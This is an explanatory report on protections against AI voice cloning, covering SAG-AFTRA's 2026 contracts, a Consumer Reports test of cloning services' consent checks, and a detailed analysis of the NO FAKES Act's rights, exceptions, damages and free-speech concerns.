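SAG-AFTRA's film and television contract is much more detailed than either law. The 2023 version generally required a producer to get consent for each use of a replica, according to the union's *Instagram Live Q & A on AI*. The producer could get consent for several episodes at once, but had to identify each episode, describe the use, and ask again if its plans changed.

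SAG-AFTRA members ratified a new four-year contract on June 4, 2026, with 91.42 percent of returned ballots in favor, according to the union's magazine, SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026). The contract closes several loopholes, according to the union's summary, which was reprinted in part as Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Producers can now make a replica from ordinary footage without scanning the actor, so the contract gives those replicas the same protections as scanned ones. Producers could already alter a performance without new consent if they stayed within what was "scripted". That word now refers only to a script the actor had received by the last day she performed the scene, so a producer can't rely on one written later.

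The change most relevant to voices is that producers will need an actor's consent to use a replica to dub their performance into another language, which they have been allowed to do without asking. The requirement applies only to productions that start principal photography on or after July 1, 2027.

Some actors have replicas that they or another company made. Producers already needed consent to use one, but the price was negotiable. They must now pay at least the minimum day rate, plus residuals (payments for reuse) if a live performance would have earned them. Producers can't use a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could have refused to work. They must also limit access to replicas. A producer that transfers a replica to another company stays responsible for it unless the union approves the new owner's finances and the new owner accepts the same obligations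 in writing.

Training is again the weak point. If a producer sells an unaffiliated company the right to train a publicly available commercial AI system on union performances, the producer must notify the union and discuss the license if asked. The summary lists no right for the actor to refuse and no guaranteed share of the money. A license to an affiliated company, or for a system that only a studio uses, doesn't require notice. The narrator's one-sentence ban on training would give her more control than these terms do.

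Voice actors in television animation have a separate contract. The new version adopts the AI improvements from the live-action deal and keeps provisions written for animation, according to Lang (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*. Members approved it on October 29 with 94.5 percent of the vote, and it runs through June 2030, according to Ray (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*. These terms do not bind a company that hires a narrator through a freelance website without a union contract.

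### How six cloning services checked for consent

Contracts don't help when the person making the clone has no dealings with the speaker. *Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes how Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, checked what would stop such a person. Researchers chose six free or cheap products and tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio, as any stranger could.

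They succeeded easily with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which only asked customers to tick a box or otherwise promise that they had the right to clone the voice. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, tried to check whether customers had that right. Brookman says both required the customer to speak a specific phrase. NBC Miami describes Resemble's check as a live recording, which the researchers beat by playing existing audio from a computer. By that account, only Descript's check was much of an obstacle.

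Four of the six companies, including Descript, asked only for a name, an email address or both to open an account. A victim who subpoenas one of them may therefore get only a made-up name. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* recommended collecting credit card details to make fraudulent clips traceable to a customer, and argued that products with minimal safeguards may already break consumer protection law.

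Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the test was small and that some of its information came from the companies themselves, not all of which replied. The test is also from March 2025, and there is little public evidence of what the six companies have changed in their checks since then. Lovo has gone bankrupt, and Meta bought the company behind PlayHT in July 2025. The results are good evidence that a tick-box doesn't stop anyone, but a customer can't use them to work out which service is safest today.

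### Spoken consent and lists of famous voices

In a spoken consent check, the service usually displays a statement for the customer to read aloud. Software checks that the words are right, then compares the voice with the sample the customer wants to clone. The service refuses to clone the voice if they don't match. In Microsoft's version for business customers, the speaker gives her name and the name of the company that will use the synthetic voice, so a recording made for one company shouldn't work for another.

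Descript's check can fail if someone first clones the voice with a different service and has that clone read the statement. A new script for every customer, which Consumer Reports recommends, stops people from reusing an old recording but not from doing this. Some cloning software is also open source, so people can run it on their own computers without signing up for anything. The report's author acknowledged to Claburn, a reporter for *The Register*, that this complicates any safeguards the companies adopt. Consent checks still seem worth having, because they stop casual misuse and take an honest customer about a minute.

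Some companies also block the cloning of famous voices. In early 2024 ElevenLabs announced a list of "no-go voices" that started with candidates in American and British elections. The service compares each new sample with stored voices and refuses a close match. Consumer Reports recommends such lists for "influential figures", including celebrities and politicians, a group that includes Taylor Swift but few of her fans.

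Companies couldn't add everybody to the list. They would need a voice sample from each person, and many people would reasonably refuse to give a cloning company the voice they want to protect. False matches would also increase as the list grew. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. It would block about 1 percent of honest customers with 1,000 famous voices on the list, and nearly all of them with a million. A spoken consent check avoids this problem because it compares the customer with only one sample, so it is the better safeguard for people who aren't famous.

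### If the voice is already online

Deleting old videos does little for someone with years of them, since other people may have copies and one short clip may be enough to clone a voice. It makes more sense for someone whose only public recording is a long, clear one, such as a lecture. A lecturer could ask her school to put the recording behind a login, which would keep out strangers but not colleagues or students with access.

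She can do more to limit what a clone would be useful for. Brookman quotes a Consumer Reports member who had worked in law enforcement and intelligence for more than 60 years and was still fooled by a caller who sounded like a nephew and knew family details. Another member heard a perfect imitation of her grandson but wasn't fooled, because he calls her "Gramma Beth" and the caller didn't. Hiding a public list of relatives may therefore protect a family better than hiding a few videos.

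She should also ask her bank to turn off any system that accepts her voice as a password, because she can't change her voice after someone copies it, as she could a password. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used a clone of his voice to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank in Britain.

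## What a federal right over digital replicas would change

The NO FAKES Act would give everyone, famous or not, a US federal right to decide who may publish realistic AI copies of their voice or appearance. Currently, people whose voices have been cloned depend on state law, which they often can't afford to use. The bill would ease both problems, but it hasn't become law, and one senator has blocked it twice.

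### How far the bill has got

Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, reintroduced the NO FAKES Act on May 20, 2026, with eight Republican and seven Democratic co-sponsors. House members introduced their own version the same day. *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, counts this as the fourth attempt in about three years, after a discussion draft in 2023 and bills in 2024 and 2025.

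The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously by voice vote on June 18, according to Donaldson (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight. The committee was less united than the vote suggests. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) names four senators who raised concerns, mostly about free speech, including Ted Cruz of Texas.

On September 30 Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and one of the bill's main sponsors, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which skips a formal vote but fails if any senator objects. Cruz objected, although he had supported the bill in committee, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Coons complained that the bill was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Giella reports that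 Cruz blocked a second attempt on November 17, and that the House version had gone to the House Judiciary Committee. No later step had been reported by early December.

Senate leaders could still schedule ordinary debate and a vote on the bill despite an objection, but that uses up floor time, and this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If the House and Senate haven't both passed the bill by then, its sponsors will have to start again. They have also tried to attach it to a larger package. In June the White House was negotiating a deal in which Congress would block state AI laws and pass several online safety bills, including this one, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). Cruz told President Trump over the summer that the package had no realistic path through the Senate, Raw Story reports.

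### What the right covers

The committee rewrote parts of the bill before sending it to the full Senate. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines a digital replica as a newly created, computer-generated, "highly realistic" representation that is "readily identifiable" as someone's voice or appearance. The definition applies only if the person did not give the performance, or if the replica changes the fundamental character of one they did give.

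This definition covers a good voice clone but not a human impressionist. Bette Midler would still have to rely on state law to sue an advertiser who hired her former backup singer to imitate her.

The bill would prohibit making a replica available to the public without permission, even if nothing is being sold, which makes it much broader than most state publicity laws. Whoever faked the voice of Eric Eiswert, the Maryland principal, might have owed him money under the bill even if the recording had not harmed his reputation. But the recording was first emailed to a few staff members, and a court might not count that as making it available to the public. Blackburn has promoted the bill as a tool against online scams. It would cover a fake advertisement on a website, but probably not a scammer who phones one woman in her grandson's voice.

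People who merely share a replica are liable only if they know it is an unauthorized replica or deliberately avoid finding out. Most of those who shared the Eiswert recording would therefore not be liable to him.

The bill would also ban products designed mainly to copy specifically identified people without permission, and products marketed for that purpose. A website that advertised "Make Taylor Swift say anything" would probably be illegal. The ban would not cover a general cloning service that accepts any voice, even if its only safeguard is a box for customers to tick. The bill also would not restrict training an AI system on someone's voice.

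An AI label is no defense, so an advertisement that satisfies the EU's labeling rule would still need the person's permission.

### The exceptions

The bill would let news, public affairs and sports programs use a replica that is relevant to their subject. Documentaries and biographical works could also use one, and even fictionalize a little, unless they gave the false impression that the person had taken part. The bill would also allow replicas in "bona fide" commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, as long as the use is consistent with the public interest. It would exempt fleeting uses, and advertisements for works that the other exceptions cover. None of these exceptions would apply to sexually explicit replicas.

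In June the committee added a limit that mainly affects people who aren't famous. A publisher isn't liable if the resemblance is "purely coincidental" and the person either has no public recognition or has a voice without commercial value. A rule like this seems necessary, since almost any synthetic voice will sound like somebody. But it lets a company answer an unknown person's complaint by claiming coincidence, and the evidence that it copied her voice is probably in the company's own files.

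Well-known people don't have this problem. David Greene, the former NPR host who is suing Google, is publicly recognized and has earned his living with his voice. If the bill applied to his case, Google couldn't avoid liability just by showing that the resemblance was coincidental. It could still argue that listeners would not readily identify the voice as Greene's, or that it never knew it was publishing a replica of him.

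### Licenses and heirs

The right would be a form of property, but a person couldn't sell it outright while alive, and creditors couldn't take it in bankruptcy. A person could license it for up to ten years at a time. The license would have to be in writing, be signed by that person and describe the intended uses in reasonable detail. For anyone under 18, the license could last until the eighteenth birthday or for five years, whichever comes first, and a court would have to approve it. Union contracts that deal with replicas could set different terms.

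These rules would rule out the museum company's first offer to its narrator, which covered her voice forever and for any purpose. Unlike the California and New York laws on vague clauses, they would protect her even if her own lawyer had negotiated the contract, and even if the clone did work she would never have done in person. But they wouldn't apply to contracts signed before the bill became law, so they wouldn't help a narrator who accepted such a clause in 2019. Even after a new license ends, the company could keep using recordings it had already made if the license allowed that.

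After a person's death, the right passes to the heirs for ten years. They can renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they show that the voice or likeness was in authorized public use during the previous two years. A film or sound recording on sale counts if people can readily identify the person in it. Swift's heirs could therefore keep renewing until the 70-year limit as long as her albums were available, but a nurse's family would usually lose the right after ten years.

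### Removal and damages

Under the bill, a person who finds a replica of herself could send the platform a signed notice that identifies her and the clip and states in good faith that no exception applies. The platform would have to remove the clip "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible". This deadline is vaguer than the 48-hour limit for intimate images, but a platform that ignored the notice would risk paying damages. Websites' usual immunity for what users post wouldn't protect them from this claim.

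Sites that mainly host users' uploads would also have to remove later copies of the same clip. They would use a digital fingerprint, an identifier calculated from the file, to find them.

To find out who posted a clip, the person could ask a court clerk for a subpoena to the platform without filing a lawsuit first. She would have three years to sue from when she discovered the replica or should have discovered it. The table shows the minimum she could recover for each work that contained the replica, such as a song or a video.

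| Who broke the rule | Minimum per work |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 |
| A company that isn't an online service | $25,000 |
| An online service that tried in good faith to follow the removal rules | $25,000 |
| An online service that didn't try | $5,000 per display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 |

If her actual losses plus the defendant's profits came to more, she would get that amount instead. Courts could add punitive damages for willful violations. A defendant who lost would have to pay her legal fees, but she would have to pay the defendant's only if she had sued in bad faith.

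### A nurse and a supplement

Suppose a hospital posts a video in which a nurse explains how to wash your hands. A supplement company clones her voice from the video and uses it in an online advertisement, in which an unnamed nurse recommends the company's sleeping pills. Two of her colleagues recognize the voice.

The advertisement doesn't fall under any of the bill's exceptions, such as those for news and satire. The nurse's hardest task would be to show that the voice is "readily identifiable" as hers, because the bill doesn't specify who has to recognize it. The company would argue that recognition by two colleagues isn't enough. She could reply that the bill protects every individual, and that most individuals are recognizable only to people who know them. The colleagues' testimony that they recognized her voice would give her some initial evidence, and a match with the hospital video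 would help her answer any claim that the resemblance is a coincidence.

| Question | Her position today | Her position under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Does she have a claim? | Clear in Tennessee, likely in New York, uncertain in California | Yes, in every state, if the voice is identifiable as hers |
| How does she get the clip removed? | The platform's own complaint process | A legal notice that the platform ignores at its own risk |
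| How does she identify an anonymous seller? | Usually a lawsuit against "John Doe", then a subpoena | A subpoena from a court clerk |
| What is the least she can win? | $750 in California, $1,000 in Illinois, no fixed minimum in New York or Tennessee | $25,000 from a company, $5,000 from an individual |
| Whose legal fees does she pay if she loses? | Both sides', under California's statute | Normally only her own |

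The last two rows would make the most practical difference. With the same odds and legal bills as the podcaster in Fresno, the nurse would have a 60 percent chance of gaining $25,000 and a 40 percent chance of losing the $40,000 she spent on lawyers. On average she would lose about $1,000, whereas the podcaster could expect to lose about $29,000. A lawyer might take the nurse's case without charging her in advance, because the company would have to pay the fees if it lost.

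If the seller is abroad, uses a false name and has no American bank account, the nurse would get the advertisement and any identical copies removed, but would probably get no money.

### Would it be a national minimum?

The bill's supporters argue that protection shouldn't depend on where someone lives or how famous they are. SAG-AFTRA published an open letter supporting it with more than 16,000 signatures, according to Roll Call. The Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, also supports it (Siler, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*). Senator Marsha Blackburn's office (2026) lists the American Medical Association as a supporter too, presumably because a trusted doctor's voice could be copied to sell pills.

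The wording mostly supports their argument. The right belongs to "each individual", with no test of fame, and the fixed damages are the same for a nurse as for a singer. The coincidence rule is the main exception. Some supporters would also gain powers that ordinary people wouldn't. For example, a record label with an exclusive contract could sue over a replica of its artist, which is one reason for the industry's enthusiasm in RIAA's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026).

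The entertainment lawyer Novika Ishar told Giella that Congress should set a minimum and let states such as New York and California go further. The bill would do only part of this. It would preserve state digital replica rights that existed on January 2, 2025, including those under Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the Illinois law that took effect a day earlier. It would also let states regulate sexual and election-related replicas. But it would override other, newer state claims over replicas in "expressive works", a term it doesn't define. A state could probably still pass a stronger law on cloned voices in pill advertisements, but not on cloned voices in songs.

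The technology trade group NetChoice makes the opposite complaint, that the bill fails to deliver the uniform standard its sponsors promised. NetChoice is right, because a company would have to follow both the federal rule and any older state laws that applied. But this helps a person whose voice is cloned, because she could choose the stronger claim.

### Satire and political speech

Cruz objected on the Senate floor that the bill might apply to satire from sites such as *The Onion*, or to the AI-generated images and videos that Trump shares. This seems mostly wrong as a prediction about who would win in court. The bill exempts satire by name and, unlike the exception for documentaries, the one for satire doesn't depend on whether the audience is fooled, so *The Onion* would have a strong defense.

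The fabricated Swift endorsement that Trump reposted in 2024 would be hard to defend as satire if he presented it as real. Even then, he would be liable only if he knew it was an unauthorized replica. The bill also lets individuals avoid liability by promptly removing a replica once they learn of it.

Serious political speech is less clearly protected than jokes. Suppose a campaign uses a clone of a senator's voice to read aloud a statement he once published. The words are accurate, but he never spoke them, and the clip isn't satire. The campaign would call it criticism. The senator would say that an actor could have read the statement, so the campaign didn't need his voice. The words "bona fide" and "public interest" leave a judge room to decide either way. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, raised a similar but broader concern in committee, warning that the bill could unintentionally chill free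 speech.

### Why platforms might remove too much

Removal is a more serious problem than losing in court, because a platform has to decide long before a judge does. In a joint letter, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and other organizations warned of a "heckler's veto", in which one complaint is enough to silence lawful speech. EFF argues that platforms will remove material before looking into the complaint.

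The bill gives platforms a financial incentive to remove sketches that are probably lawful. If a platform's lawyer is 95 percent sure a sketch is lawful satire, leaving it up still carries a 5 percent chance of owing at least $25,000. That averages out to at least $1,250 before legal fees, and few sketches earn a platform that much. If the platform removes the sketch, it owes the complainant nothing, and the bill doesn't make it compensate the comedian.

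EFF also objects that the bill gives "no protection for a platform's judgment" about difficult cases. The bill does give a little, because a platform that reasonably but wrongly believes a clip isn't a digital replica owes only actual damages. That limit doesn't cover a platform that reasonably but wrongly believes a replica is satire, which is harder to judge. Extending the limit to the bill's exceptions would meet much of EFF's objection without weakening the nurse's claim, since no platform could reasonably mistake her advertisement for satire.

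A comedian can object to a removal by sending a counter-notification, but the procedure is much harder than filing the complaint. The complainant needs only an electronic signature, while the comedian has to sign on paper in front of a notary, give his address, make his statement under penalty of perjury and agree that a federal court can hear a case against him. If the platform decides to restore the clip, it must send the complainant a copy of the counter-notification, so an anonymous satirist would have to reveal himself to the politician he was mocking. The platform must then wait at least 14 days. If a campaign got a sketch removed ten days before an election, it would return after the vote, if at all. NetChoice calls the process "unworkable", which is probably true for an amateur who makes short jokes.

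The bill does punish false complaints. Anyone who sends a notice without considering the exceptions in good faith can owe $25,000, or the other side's losses and legal costs if those are higher. EFF's *Tell Congress* (2026) calls these penalties too weak to deter a malicious person. The $25,000 is five times what an individual owes for publishing a replica, but to get it the satirist has to sue and prove that the sender didn't consider the exceptions in good faith. Someone with 300 followers probably won't do that, even if a television network might.

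EFF's claim that platforms would essentially have to filter for anything that might be a digital replica is weaker, because the bill requires them to look only for later copies of a clip that someone has already reported. The bill defines a fingerprint as something practically certain not to match different material, and it states that platforms have no other duty to monitor. A platform might choose to run a broader filter to avoid complaints, but the bill doesn't require one.

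The narrow fingerprint also has drawbacks. If a platform used one, the supplement company could cut half a second from the advertisement and post it again, and the nurse would have to send another notice. A teacher who reposted the identical file under the heading "Don't fall for this" might find it removed, even though she was criticizing the fake.

The free-speech group FIRE has warned that the ban on certain tools could apply to open-source developers whose models sometimes produce a voice resembling a real person's. This criticism seems to address the 2025 bill and doesn't apply well to the 2026 wording, because a general model isn't designed mainly to copy a specifically identified person. TikTok and YouTube, however, support the bill, perhaps because it would protect them from damages if they followed its removal procedure.

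### Should a voice be property?

María Salazar, the bill's main sponsor in the House, sums up the bill as "you own your identity", according to Ripon Advance's *Updated NO FAKES Act proposed by Salazar, Blackburn*. Edina Harbinja, a British legal academic, would rather protect a voice as part of the person than as tradable property. EFF shares some of her doubts. It complained that the original bill "just federalized an image-licensing system" and argued in 2026 that the real concern with replicas is privacy.

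Either kind of right could get the nurse what she wants, which is the advertisement taken down and some compensation. The two approaches can therefore give her much the same result if she never signs anything, but the choice between them matters if someone asks her to sign.

A call center could ask a 23-year-old employee on her first day to sign a license letting it use a clone of her voice to answer customers' calls for ten years. The license would be valid under the NO FAKES Act if it were in writing and described the use, since ten years is within the bill's time limit. The bill sets no minimum payment, doesn't stop the company from refusing to hire her if she won't sign, and gives her no right to change her mind. If she left after six months, the clone could go on answering calls for another nine and a half years, perhaps replacing her former colleagues. When the license ran out, the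 company could ask her for a new one.

She might not notice that she had agreed. The bill requires a signature, but American law often counts a click as a signature. A company could therefore argue that an app's terms of service are a valid license if they describe the use specifically enough.

If the right instead treated her voice as part of her person, she might be able to withdraw her consent when she left the job, as people generally can under European data protection law when a company relies on their consent. European regulators also doubt that employees can consent freely, because they may lose the job if they refuse. A law based on that doubt could prevent the company from relying on her first-day form at all.

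But a right to withdraw can cost people money. A publisher of language courses might pay a voice actor $5,000 to license her clone for three guaranteed years, but only $1,000 if she could end the deal at any time, because it would then have to record the courses again. If she needs the $5,000 more than the freedom to leave, it would be odd to protect her dignity by stopping her from taking the better deal. Treating a voice as property also suits people who want to leave something to their children, and it makes compensation easier to justify when nobody can prove hurt feelings.

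A law can combine personality rights with property rights. Manfred Lehmann relied on a German personality right and still received a license fee, and Equity's plan for Britain also combines the two. The NO FAKES Act does too, because unlike ordinary property, a living person's voice could not be sold permanently or seized by creditors.

The call center worker needs more protection than this mixture gives her, but the bill could provide it while still treating her voice as property. Congress could require that if an employer makes a replica license a condition of a job, the license ends when the job does. The voice actor could still sell the publisher a license guaranteed for three years, because she isn't its employee. To keep using the worker's replica after she left, the call center would have to make her an offer she was free to refuse.
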